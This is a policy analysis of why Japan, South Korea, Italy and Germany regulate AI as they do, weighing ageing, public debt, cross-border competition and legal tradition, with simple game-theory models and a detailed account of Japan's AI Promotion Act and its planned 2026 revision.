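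Company tax looks most like a race between countries. The average statutory rate fell from 28.0 per cent in 2000 to 21.7 per cent in 2019 and then stayed near that level, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2025* (2025). The agreement of more than 140 jurisdictions on a minimum tax of 15 per cent may have helped to stop the fall, according to RegFollower's (2024) report on an earlier edition. Revenue held up better than rates. By 2023 company tax raised 3.6 per cent of GDP in high-income jurisdictions and 3.1 per cent in low-income ones, where it had raised 0.8 per cent in 2000, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026).

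### A game between two governments

A simple game can illustrate both conditions for a race to loosen rules. Two countries each have AI activity worth 10 to their governments. Each chooses strict or light rules, and light rules cause harm of 3 at home. If only one country has light rules, it draws activity worth 4 from the other.

If both governments keep strict rules, each gets 10. If only one adopts light rules, it gains 4 from the other country and loses 3 because of the light rules, so it ends up with 11 and the strict country with 6. If both adopt light rules, neither gains from the other, and each gets 10 − 3 = 7. Light rules are therefore better for each government whatever the other does, giving it 11 instead of 10 if the other stays strict and 7 instead of 6 if it doesn't. Game theorists call this dominance. Both governments choose light rules and end up with 7, when they could have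 had 10 if both had stayed strict.

The result changes if only 2 moves from the strict country to the light one. A country that goes light alone now gets 9, less than the 10 it gets when both are strict. A country that stays strict against a light rival gets 8, more than the 7 it gets when both are light. Each country therefore does better with strict rules, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that both treasuries are strained and value each unit of activity twice as highly, while the harm still counts as 3. The 2 units that move are worth 4, more than the harm, so light rules dominate again. If no activity moves, however, doubling its value doesn't change the choice, because each government keeps its 20 under either set of rules and light rules only add the harm.

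| | Both strict | One light, one strict | Both light | Dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 moves | 10 each | Light 11, strict 6 | 7 each | Light |
| 2 moves | 10 each | Light 9, strict 8 | 7 each | Strict |
| 2 moves, activity valued double | 20 each | Light 21, strict 16 | 17 each | Light |
| Nothing moves, activity valued double | 20 each | Light 17, strict 20 | 17 each | Strict |

In general, light rules dominate when

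v × m > h

where v is the weight the government puts on activity, m is the activity that moves and h is the harm at home. A strained budget raises v, but v counts for nothing when m is zero. When m is already larger than h, a government undercuts even with a healthy budget. Debt changes the decision only in between, where some activity moves but not enough to tempt a comfortable treasury.

In that middle range, strain on one country can loosen its rules without loosening the other's. If 2 moves and only the first country is strained, it chooses light rules and gets 21. The second country stays strict because it gets 8 that way and would get 7 if it followed. An observer would see the indebted country loosen its rules and the solvent one keep them strict, as the pressure explanation predicts, although the cause is a mobile industry together with a strained budget.

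The game leaves out the main claim of the pressure explanation, that rules prevent useful AI at home even if nothing crosses a border. If g is the activity that light rules create at home, the condition becomes v × (m + g) > h. An ageing country might have a large g and a small m.

It also assumes that each country suffers only the harm from its own rules. If half the harm from light rules falls on the other country, a government counts only 1.5 of the 3. With 2 moving to the country with lighter rules, loosening alone yields 10.5, compared with 10 if both stay strict. Light rules are then the better choice whatever the other country does, even without any strain on the budget, and both countries again end up with 7.

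### What can move in AI

Frontier developers are the most mobile part of the industry. They can move their staff, headquarters and training runs to another country, though a training run needs a very large supply of electricity and chips. Abiri quotes several companies that have raised the possibility of moving. OpenAI told the British government that companies choose where to train models according to regulatory clarity, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance. In a survey by Tech Nation, a network for British start-ups, 43 per cent of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. The companies and founders making these statements gain if governments believe them. They also mix rules with other reasons for moving. Anthropic, in the American submission that Abiri cites, warned that developers might have to relocate because of energy supply.

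Moving abroad does not always free a company from AI rules. The EU AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever they are trained, so a company that moves from Berlin to Dubai must still comply if it wants European customers. Its stronger threat is to stop offering its product in the EU. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned law, but he took this back within days. A developer that withdraws from a market loses all its sales there, so the threat is weaker in a large market. Germany and Italy share a market of about 450 million people, whereas Japan and South Korea each negotiate alone.

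Hospitals cannot move, and most of the harm from their mistakes falls on local patients, so competition gives a government almost no reason to loosen duties on the hospital itself. These duties include training staff and having a doctor review the software's diagnosis. But a supplier that finds its own duties too costly can keep its diagnostic software out of the country. Factories fall between these cases. A car plant will not relocate over a documentation rule, but its cars compete with foreign ones, and the manufacturer can build its next plant elsewhere. Fear of falling behind therefore matters more in German industry than it would in German nursing.

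Competition between countries would produce nearly the opposite pattern to ageing. It puts the most pressure on rules for frontier developers, who can move or withhold their models and whose most severe risks cross borders. But few of those developers are based in the four countries, so those countries' governments have little to lose if developers relocate and more to lose if new models arrive late.

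### Races between developers

Governments that host developers may also worry about who gets to a powerful system first. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled such a race in *To regulate or not*. Teams compete over several rounds for a large final prize and earn smaller benefits along the way. A team can follow safety precautions, which takes money and time, or ignore them and work s times as fast. In each round, a careless team may be caught and earn nothing. It may also suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains, with probability p if it is careless throughout. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

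When the prize is close and much larger than the benefits along the way, speed decides the race. Two careful teams can each expect half the prize. Two careless teams also split it, but they finish s times sooner and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. All the teams are therefore better off being careful when 1 > s × (1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/s

That does not mean that they will be careful. Against a careful rival, a careless team takes the whole prize. A team that does not know which kind of rival it will meet can expect half the prize or nothing if it is careful, and the whole or half if it is careless. Adding up each pair, care wins only when 1 > 3s × (1 − p), or

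p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If careless teams work one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds for the chance of disaster are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, teams are careful without regulation. Between the thresholds, all teams would gain if everyone were careful, but they cut corners, so Han and colleagues see a need for regulation. With a 60 per cent chance of disaster, for example, mutual care is worth 0.5 of the prize to each team and mutual carelessness only 0.3, but carelessness still spreads. Below 0.33, speed produces more welfare in the model, and safety rules reduce it. The range between the thresholds widens as more teams join the race.

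When the prize is far off, the steady benefits along the way matter more than the prize, and careful teams generally do better. Han and colleagues also find cases where strict monitoring discourages risks that would have been worth taking. They conclude that regulators need to know how close the goal is before they act. This is hard to apply because no regulator knows the number of rounds left (W) or p.

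The more serious objection is that the model measures welfare by averaging the gains of the teams in the race, which leaves out the public. In the main version, a disaster hurts only the team that caused it. Han and colleagues report similar results when the teams share the damage, but that version leaves out the public too. A model that favours cutting corners at a 30 per cent risk of disaster would produce a different result if the disaster also harmed millions of bystanders.

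The players in the model are also developers, not governments, and regulation applies to every team alike. In practice, a government can restrain only developers that operate or sell in its jurisdiction. If it slows only some of the teams, it may change who wins without making the race safer. A government that understands this has a reason to regulate a national champion lightly, and an equally good reason to seek an agreement that binds all the teams.

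### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks that governments overestimate what they can gain by loosening AI rules. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and traces it through speeches and company submissions, mainly in the United States and China. The belief assumes that a short burst of speed turns into a lasting lead, that safety rules slow firms enough to matter, and that getting ahead adds more to national security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri argues that all three assumptions are false, and that countries which act on them make one another less safe.

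He cites the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models as evidence against a lasting lead. On a public leaderboard where users compare answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Ideas spread through open models and researchers who change jobs, and falling costs help those who follow. This is strong evidence that leads in chatbot quality are short, but weaker evidence that they are worthless, since a few months may matter if those ahead can use their systems to speed up their own research. Whether a lead lasts matters less for Japan, South Korea, Italy and Germany, because their leaders talk of AI mainly as a source of productivity.

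Abiri's evidence that rules do not slow firms is mixed. He cites a British regulatory sandbox, in which financial firms test products under supervision. Participating firms received authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual and raised about 15 per cent more funding. But the regulator picks the participants and gives them extra help with the rules, so their success is poor evidence about strict duties. Abiri also points out that China has regulated generative AI since 2023 and that a mandatory security review delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. That undermines the claim that Chinese firms face no rules, but it also shows a rule slowing a firm down. He concedes that badly designed regulation does harm, and cites American banking rules that raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

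On security, Abiri argues that racing without safeguards spreads tools for disinformation and cyberattacks, then makes biological weapons easier to build, and finally risks AI systems that nobody controls. Because these harms cross borders, they resemble the version of the game in which each government ignores half the damage it causes.

Even if Abiri is right that governments are wrong to deregulate for fear of rivals, the competition explanation requires only that they believe activity will move. His quotations are good evidence that many politicians believe this, or find it useful to say so. He interprets the final version of China's 2023 rules as a response to competition, since it dropped a general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and content controls. He admits that Chinese policymaking is opaque, and he has to infer the motive from public statements and successive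 drafts.

### What the competition explanation predicts

If competition drives AI policy, governments will loosen their rules after rivals do, regardless of how old their populations are or how much they owe. A young country with sound finances should respond as readily as an old one with heavy debts, as long as it has firms it could lose.

The simplest game doesn't quite produce this pattern, because a government that does better with light rules whatever its rival does has no reason to wait. Following makes more sense if governments mind losing firms more than they value gaining them, as the Delaware case suggests. Suppose 2 units move, budgets are healthy, and each unit lost counts double. Going light first still gives 9 instead of 10, so neither country wants to start. But staying strict against a light rival now gives 10 − 4 = 6, while following gives 7. Both countries can stay strict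 indefinitely, but if one loosens its rules, perhaps for reasons of its own, the other follows.

If competition between countries loosens AI rules, governments should loosen theirs after rivals do, and tighten them, or at least stop loosening, when rivals adopt stricter ones. The United States turned towards lighter rules in early 2025, so any loosening that began earlier needs another explanation. Germany and Italy cannot undercut each other in the text of the AI Act, which binds both, but they can compete by enforcing it less strictly. They can also press together for lighter EU rules to compete with the rest of the world.

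When several countries loosen AI rules at around the same time, competition is not necessarily the cause. Governments copy one another, as they did in their policies on telephone and power companies, and the same multinational firms lobby in every capital. A new generation of models may also alarm or excite all of them at once. The evidence for competition would be more convincing if a government loosened rules only on activity that could move abroad, or if it named the firms it expected to lose in its internal assessments.

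## The view that cautious voters and legal tradition outweigh the budget

Ageing, debt and foreign rivals push a government to loosen its AI rules only if looser rules bring it something it wants, and they may not. A government that needs hospitals and offices to adopt AI may need rules that make people willing to use it. Its voters are getting older, and older people may be warier of the technology. A heavily indebted state is also the least able to pay for a disaster caused by AI. The institutional explanation gives the budget little weight either way, because each country tends to regulate AI the way it has regulated other things.

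### Trust and adoption

Buyers often cannot tell a good AI system from a bad one before they use it. The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970, with used cars as his example, that this can ruin a market. Suppose a hospital would pay 100 for a diagnostic program that works and 20 for one that doesn't, and that the good program costs 70 to make and the bad one 10. If half the programs on sale are bad and the hospital cannot tell which, it will pay no more than 60. Makers of good programs then lose money and leave, and only bad programs remain. If the law requires a test that costs the maker 15 and that only good programs pass, the hospital will pay up to 100 for a program that costs 85 to make and test. The sale goes ahead, so in this example the rule increases the use of AI.

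With the same numbers, the argument fails if the test costs more than 30, because the good programs would then leave the market too, or if more than five programs in eight are good, because the hospital would then pay over 70 without any test. A private certifier might also do the job as well as a regulator. And the argument covers only rules that protect the buyer. An employer who buys software to rank job applicants wants to know whether it finds good staff, but has much less reason to care about suitable people it wrongly rejects. Wanting employers to trust AI therefore gives a government little reason to keep rules that protect applicants.

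Surveys give the argument mixed support. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. The New Times reports that 70 per cent thought regulation was necessary, and Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that only 43 per cent thought current rules were adequate. But 66 per cent already used AI regularly, while 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth of respondents used it regularly without being willing to trust it. Distrust evidently does not stop people from using a chatbot, but it may matter more when a hospital wants to use AI on a patient.

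In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people how far they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 70 per cent of Germans had at least some trust, against 55 per cent of South Koreans, 41 per cent of Japanese and 37 per cent of Italians. In all four countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were also more trusting. In Italy, 57 per cent of those who were more excited trusted their country to regulate AI, against 27 per cent of those who were more concerned. Good supervision may make people more excited about AI, but cheerful people may also trust more things in general, and supporters of the governing party tend to have more trust in the state to regulate AI.

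If trust does drive adoption, Italy and Japan, the two countries with the most debt, have the most to gain from credible rules. That is the reverse of what the pressure explanation suggests. But a new law will reassure few people who doubt that the state can enforce it.

### Older voters

The Pew survey also asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Outside the United States, it covered 28,333 adults in 24 countries, or about 1,200 per country. Interviewers reached people in the four countries by phone.

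| Percentage of adults, early 2025 | Japan | South Korea | Italy | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 28 | 16 | 50 | 29 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 55 | 61 | 37 | 53 |
| More excited than concerned | 16 | 22 | 12 | 17 |
| More concerned, ages 18–34 | 14 | no significant age gap | 34 | 20 |
| More concerned, ages 50 and over | 38 | no significant age gap | 58 | 35 |

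Older people were clearly more concerned in three of the four countries, though older Italians were less likely to answer. But the differences between countries are larger than age can explain. In both Italy and Japan, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 24 points. If ageing moved ten adults in every hundred from the youngest group to the oldest, concern in either country would rise by only 2.4 points, but concern in Italy is 22 points higher than in Japan. Italians under 35 are about as concerned as Germans over 50. Japan has the oldest population of the four, but its level of concern is below the 25-country median of 34 per cent.

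The age gap in attitudes to AI may not last. Unfamiliarity could explain part of it, since 77 per cent of young Japanese had heard a lot about AI, compared with 39 per cent of those over 50. People who are now 45 will have used AI for decades when they retire.

Young people are now often more worried than older people about AI's effect on jobs. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 per cent in 2024. People aged 30 to 64 were just as likely to expect this, and those over 65 slightly less so. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June and that the youngest were the most likely to say AI would harm society and themselves. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European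 Commission found similar fears among younger workers. Because retired people have no job to lose, an ageing electorate might care more about AI in health care or about fraud, and less about rules on hiring and dismissal.

In 2026 Pew asked people in 37 countries how they expected AI to affect the number of jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes growing concern in some places. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), the median share expecting fewer jobs was 46 per cent. South Korea, where few people had been mainly concerned about AI a year earlier, tied with Australia for the highest share, at 76 per cent. This counts against the claim that people in countries short of workers worry less about losing jobs to machines. But where the working-age population will shrink by more than a third,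 people may expect fewer jobs without expecting unemployment.

Answers also depend heavily on the question. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), but in Pew's 2026 survey, excited respondents outnumbered concerned ones only in Israel. In a YouGov survey of nine countries, including Germany and Italy, people were most positive about AI's effect on health care and everyday tasks, and typically most negative about its effect on jobs, news media and older people.

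The best evidence on particular uses comes from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes put the same questions to people in many countries. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, including the four discussed here. Respondents rated their worry that machines and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years, and their comfort with driverless cars and robot surgery. Japanese and South Koreans were consistently more comfortable than others with the cars and the surgery, which are close to the uses an ageing country needs. The share worried about jobs ranged from about 43 per cent in Finland to 82 per cent in the Philippines, but differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in answers. This makes national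 character a weak explanation for AI laws that differ as much as these do. The institutes collected the answers between late 2022 and early 2026, so some predate the arrival of capable chatbots.

Even a cautious electorate may not punish a government that loosens AI rules. In a June 2026 poll of 15 countries, including Germany and Japan, AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry among people's concerns, according to GZERO Media (2026). But pensions probably matter more to older voters. In the Atlantic Council's *As democracies grow old, it becomes harder to adopt sound economic policies*, Martin Mühleisen, a former IMF official, writes that older voters put pensions and health benefits first, and cites research on 29 democracies that found a consistent policy bias towards the elderly. A minister who presents AI as the alternative to a pension cut could win over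 many people who dislike AI.

### The state as insurer

Private insurers limit the losses they will cover, so governments usually pay for the largest disasters, as they did in the pandemic. They would probably have to pay for much of the damage if an AI failure shut down hospitals and payment systems across a country, or if someone used a model to start an epidemic. Governments would borrow most of that money, which is harder when they are already heavily in debt.

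The debt equation gives a rough measure of the difference. To keep its debt ratio d level, a government needs a primary balance of (r − g) × d, where r is the average interest rate on its debt and g is the growth rate. The table assumes that an accident makes each country borrow 10 per cent of GDP and raises the interest rate on all its debt by one percentage point relative to growth. It starts from the IMF's figures for 2026 debt and for average interest and growth rates in 2026–31.

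| Primary balance that holds debt level (% of GDP) | Before | After | Extra effort each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | −3.1 | −1.1 | 2.0 |
| Italy | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Germany | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| South Korea | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

The same accident would cost Japan's treasury about five times as much each year as South Korea's. This cost would build up over years as old bonds mature. Lenders would probably raise Italy's rate by more than Germany's. On these figures, Japan and Italy should be willing to pay the most to prevent an accident, and should therefore be the slowest to loosen safety rules.

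Few governments reason this way. The Atlantic Council essay says that ageing leaves governments less room to absorb major shocks, and that Italy entered the pandemic with high debt and little fiscal space, but it also explains why governments might neglect the risk. Governments that expect to lose office borrow and leave the debt to their successors. They can pass on the risk of an accident even more easily, because it does not appear in the accounts. A government close to default may even prefer to gamble, since growth would rescue it and its creditors would share the losses from a disaster, though none of the four is close to default.

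The insurer argument also applies much more to some rules than to others. A biased credit-scoring program can treat thousands of people unfairly without forcing the state to borrow. Frontier safety rules, however, are meant to prevent the kind of losses that would strain a treasury. Debt therefore gives a government a reason to support strict duties on frontier developers, even if it relaxes its deployment rules. But Japan or South Korea acting alone can do little about how an American company tests a model, and may prefer to leave that regulation to larger countries. Germany and Italy have more influence because they act through the EU.

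### Ageing and deadlock

A government may want looser rules and still fail to pass them. The Atlantic Council essay argues that ageing splits electorates. Spending shifts from public investment to pensions, younger generations build up less wealth than their parents did, and politicians respond to the growing number of older voters. Frustrated younger and middle-aged workers then become more receptive to populist parties, and coalitions become harder to form and shorter-lived. France has had five governments in three years, and Germany's two traditional mass parties together represent less than half the electorate. Reforms that raise productivity become the hardest to pass, because they hurt identifiable groups now while their benefits are spread thinly over later years.

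A divided parliament tends to leave existing law in place, so a country may struggle either to pass an AI law or to repeal one. The EU AI Act set dates for its duties to begin, so the rules would have become stricter if EU legislators had agreed on nothing. The AI omnibus shows that they could still agree on a delay.

This argument is hard to extend to AI. The essay's examples of reform are housing, retirement ages and job protection, where the losers know who they are. Few voters would notice a looser AI rule, so it ought to be one of the easier reforms for a weak coalition. Ministers can also weaken enforcement without a vote in parliament. The link between ageing and political fragmentation is weak too, since the essay describes Japan, the oldest of these countries, as having one dominant party and continuity in the civil service. Duval and colleagues also did not find that ageing held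 back deregulation.

### How each country usually regulates

According to the institutional explanation, governments use familiar tools to regulate new technologies because officials know how to use them, courts know how to interpret them, and firms already employ people who understand them.

In the 1960s, when Japan's population was young and its public debt was low, ministries were already steering industry through administrative guidance, which is advice without legal force. Firms usually follow it because they will need the same ministry's goodwill over licences and subsidies in future, though a 1993 law forbids officials to penalise those that decline. Light AI rules in Japan are therefore poor evidence that ageing or debt has had any effect. A change in the guidance itself would be better evidence.

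South Korea often passes a framework act for an industry it wants to develop. Such a law typically requires the government to write growth plans, sets up a committee, supports research and places duties on firms, while a presidential decree fills in the details. The country's AI law follows this pattern. When one ministry must both develop and regulate an industry, it is likely to enforce the rules gently from the start, even if the budget is healthy.

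German regulators think of safety largely as a property of products. A manufacturer shows that a machine or medical device meets technical standards before selling it, and for riskier products an independent testing body checks the evidence. The best known of these bodies, the TÜV associations, began by inspecting steam boilers in the nineteenth century. A German government used to this system would want the same inspectors to check the AI inside a machine under machinery law, and would see a separate AI regime as duplication. This could explain Germany's push to exempt industrial AI, but so could fear of foreign competitors. Legal tradition would be the more likely explanation if Germany accepted equally strict AI requirements within machinery law.

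In Italy, the most important institution here is the data protection authority, the Garante. EU law protects it from government instructions, and it briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023. If independent regulators decide how strict AI oversight is, the Garante would be expected to keep acting against AI firms no matter how much Italy's interest payments rise. But its powers cover only personal data. The government proposes the Garante's budget, and parliament elects its members and can give new AI powers to other agencies.

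| | If legal tradition decides | If ageing and debt decide |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Guidelines with few penalties, whatever the budget | Looser guidance as interest costs rise |
| South Korea | Promotion and duties in one law, with gentle enforcement from the start | Little loosening while debt is low, more as pension costs arrive |
| Italy | An independent regulator that stays active when money is short | Less money or power for the regulator when borrowing becomes dearer |
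| Germany | AI duties that move into product law and remain as strict | Little loosening, and mainly in sectors short of workers |

The main weakness of the institutional explanation is that traditions change slowly. They can explain why Japan and Germany regulate differently, but not why several governments began to loosen their rules within a year or two of one another. A suitable tradition is also easy to find after the event. Germany has strict data protection and works councils with a legal say over new technology in the workplace, as well as its testing bodies, so German legal tradition could also have explained a decision by Berlin to defend every line of the EU AI Act.

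Legal tradition may determine which tool a government uses, and budget pressure may determine when it uses it. Under that pressure, a Japanese ministry would rewrite its guidance, a South Korean ministry would hold back its fines, Germany would move duties into another law, and Italy would leave its regulator short of staff. Ranking the four by the strictness of their laws would mostly reflect their traditions. It is better to judge the effect of budget pressure by how far each country has moved from its own starting point, and whether it moved when its budget worsened.

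## Japan's AI law and its 2026 revision

Japanese ministries usually steer firms through advice, and until 2025 they did the same with AI. They issued guidelines and left older laws on fraud, privacy, copyright and product safety to deal with most of the harm. Since the start of 2024 the government has moved towards binding rules for the developers of the largest models, dropped the idea within a year, and taken it up again in October 2026. Ageing and debt change too slowly to explain these reversals. Borrowing costs change faster, but they rose throughout the period while policy reversed twice.

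### Towards binding rules and back

In February 2024 four lawyers and a professor working with a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) drafted a plan for legislation on frontier models, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024). They argued partly from foreign examples, noting that the EU had just agreed on its AI Act, that an American executive order of October 2023 covered powerful models, and that China was regulating too. In April the LDP promised in its *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024) to make Japan the most "AI-friendly" country in the world, using soft law and only as much binding law as necessary. In May the government's AI Strategy Team set out how the state might treat developers of high-risk AI in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024). Hiroki Habuka, writing for the American think tank CSIS in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light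 Touch for AI Regulation*, describes the February and May papers as recommending new regulation of large foundation models.

On 26 December 2024 two panels of government advisers, the AI Strategy Council and the AI Policy Study Group, adopted a draft report that turned away from this. The same day, the prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, told his ministers to prepare a bill (Jiji Press, *AI事業者協力へ法整備*, 2024). The final version, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), usually called the interim report, was published on 4 February 2025. Its central recommendation was to regulate by law only where firms could not be expected to solve a problem voluntarily.

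The advisers first pointed to Japan's low use of AI. Only 9.1 per cent of individuals used generative AI, compared with 56.3 per cent in China, 46.3 per cent in the United States and 34.6 per cent in Germany. Among companies the share was 46.8 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent in Germany and about 85 per cent in the United States and China. The advisers then argued that Japanese firms take compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them hold back more than it required, and that excessive regulation could therefore damage the country's international competitiveness for years.

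The advisers wrote about competitiveness but did not fear that firms would leave. They wanted any rules to cover foreign providers too, because exempting them would put Japanese firms at a disadvantage at home. In the terms of the game between two governments, they were concerned with the activity that light rules create at home (g) rather than the activity that crosses a border (m). The pressure explanation relies on the same mechanism, but the advisers never connected it to ageing or public debt, and the only shortage of people they discussed was of AI specialists.

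Habuka gives three reasons for the change of direction. First, AI mostly amplifies familiar dangers that existing laws already cover, and nobody could yet assess the safety of advanced models well. Second, the United States was deregulating. Third, the LDP had lost its majority in the October 2024 general election, which made ambitious legislation hard to pass.

The LDP's loss of its lower-house majority fits the timing of Japan's mild 2025 AI law better than the change in US policy does. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, more than three weeks after the panels had adopted their draft, although they could have anticipated this because he had promised it during his campaign. The LDP won back its majority in February 2026, and the government reopened the law later that year. Still, Ishiba's minority government did get an AI law through parliament in 2025, so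 the loss of the majority can explain at most why that law was so mild.

A change of advisers does not explain the reversals either. Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, three of the five people behind the February 2024 plan, also sat on the panels that produced the interim report and belong to the working group that has now returned to binding rules.

The advisers were cautious about regulation, but public opinion favoured it. They cited a KPMG survey in which 77 per cent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13 per cent thought existing rules made it safe to use, the lowest share among the 17 countries surveyed. Individuals also sent 93 per cent of the 4,557 comments in the public consultation, according to the panels' *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). Public concern helped to persuade the advisers that Japan needed an AI law, but not that the law needed penalties.

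The interim report included a table that became important later. It listed 14 risks of AI alongside the laws that already dealt with them, such as the penal code for computer viruses and labour law for biased hiring. The advisers listed no law for the last risk, that people might lose control of a highly capable general AI.

### A law without penalties

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and the Act came fully into force on 1 September. It sets up an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and which includes every cabinet minister, and requires the government to write a national AI plan. It also commits the state to supporting research, computing facilities, training and international rule-making.

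Japan's AI law imposes very few obligations on firms. Only Article 7 of its 28 articles is really addressed to them, as One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) notes, and it directs them to cooperate with government measures. Article 16 lets the state gather information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and respond with guidance and advice. A firm that ignores the advice pays no fine. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, mentions Japanese press reports that the government could publish the names of firms responsible for serious infringements. The threat of being named has some force because companies in Japan guard their reputations, but it works best against Japanese companies, and foreign companies supply most of the generative AI used in Japan.

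FPF describes the Act as a response to low adoption and investment. A government summary ranked Japan twelfth in the world for private investment in AI. The official justification, given in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), is that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many citizens feel anxious about the technology. The Act's principles include international competitiveness but do not mention the size of the workforce.

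Institutional factors explain the form of the Act well. It is a "basic law", which sets out principles and divides responsibilities within government, and it gave a legal footing to guidance that ministries were already issuing. Budget pressure had little scope to loosen regulation, because Japan had no strict AI law to relax. In 2025 the government dropped a plan to regulate, so the Act left firms under slightly more supervision than before but far less than the papers of early 2024 had proposed.

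The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025, and on 19 December the AI Strategy Headquarters issued guidelines on the proper development and use of AI. Such documents carry no penalties, but One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to ignore them because they shape what business partners and ministries expect. A second Basic Plan followed on 14 July 2026 and called for an "active and constant" review of the AI law, which had been fully in force for less than a year.

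### Where officials mention the shortage of workers

Japanese officials use the labour shortage as an argument for promoting AI. The Cabinet Office's slides *ＡＩ政策の現状* (July 2026) name three national problems: a shrinking population, weak business investment and stagnant wages. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population fell by about a fifth in 30 years, a loss of some 15 million people. The slides compare this loss with a forecast that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI will cut working hours by 17.2 per cent, equivalent to about 12 million workers. Officials concluded that AI agents and robots would "contribute to resolving the labour shortage".

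The comparison makes AI look too effective, because the 15 million people have already gone, while the 12 million are a forecast that depends on firms adopting the technology. A cut in total hours also helps only if the hours saved are in the right jobs. Automating a clerk's paperwork does not fill a vacancy for a bus driver. But the slides are good evidence of how the government thinks about AI in the workplace. They recommend robots and industry-specific AI, which is what one would choose to replace missing workers.

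Public debt is not among the three problems. If it influences the policy, it does so indirectly, through the hope of growth.

People explaining changes to Japan's AI law have pointed to other countries. In 2024 the LDP's lawyers cited the EU, the United States and China. In 2025 the advisers compared Japan's use of AI with that of the same rivals and Germany. In 2026 the government's working group cited the laws of California and the EU. Nobody appears to have defended a lighter duty by citing Japan's shortage of carers or rising interest costs. The pressure explanation predicted that officials would cite ageing or budgets when they loosened rules, and so far the official reasons for Japan's AI law do not support that prediction. The explanation could still be right, because a government that believes AI will relieve a shortage of workers has reason to worry about low adoption whether or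 not it mentions the shortage.

### One cell in four

The working group met for the first time on 28 October 2026. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told its seven members that a one-dimensional debate over whether to tighten or loosen regulation no longer fitted the problem. In May, the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) had already called for a shift from debating how strong regulation should be to what it termed the design of trust.

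At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials presented a grid that divides AI by capability on one side and risks by kind on the other, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討*, 2026).

| | Specific severe risks | All other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a set level of capability | Strong need for binding law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| All other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

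The severe risks are that criminals use AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or that a system behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. A program that ranks job applicants unfairly falls outside the top-left cell, even if it runs on the most capable model, because bias is not one of these risks. A narrow program for inspecting welds also falls outside it because its capability is limited. In effect, the officials separated frontier safety rules from deployment rules and proposed to tighten only the frontier safety rules.

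The group had practical reasons for wanting a law. Article 16 allows the state to act on infringements that have already happened, and members doubted it would let officials demand information about a danger that had not yet caused harm. Industry-specific laws govern how AI is used, but no rules cover how models are developed and tested. According to the group's outline of 18 November, some unnamed firms had also refused to cooperate when the government tried to investigate under Article 16.

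These reasons fit the government's earlier description of its approach. Ishiba said in early 2025 that the state would first give guidance and would take stronger measures if that proved insufficient. The Act itself requires the government to review how it is working and act where necessary, and the interim report also left room for new laws if risks appeared that existing rules could not handle. The 2026 revision is therefore less of a reversal than the sequence of events suggests. Japan tried its usual method of guidance on foreign developers, and some of them seem not to have responded as domestic firms do, though nobody has said publicly whether the uncooperative firms were foreign.

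### Duties with indirect penalties

The outline of 18 November, which 日本時事新聞 sets out in *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), lists five matters for the law:

- a duty on providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures,
- a duty to report serious harm, and to supply information when the government asks for it,
- powers for the government to issue recommendations and orders,
- penalties for failing to report or for defying an order, and
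- a larger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute.

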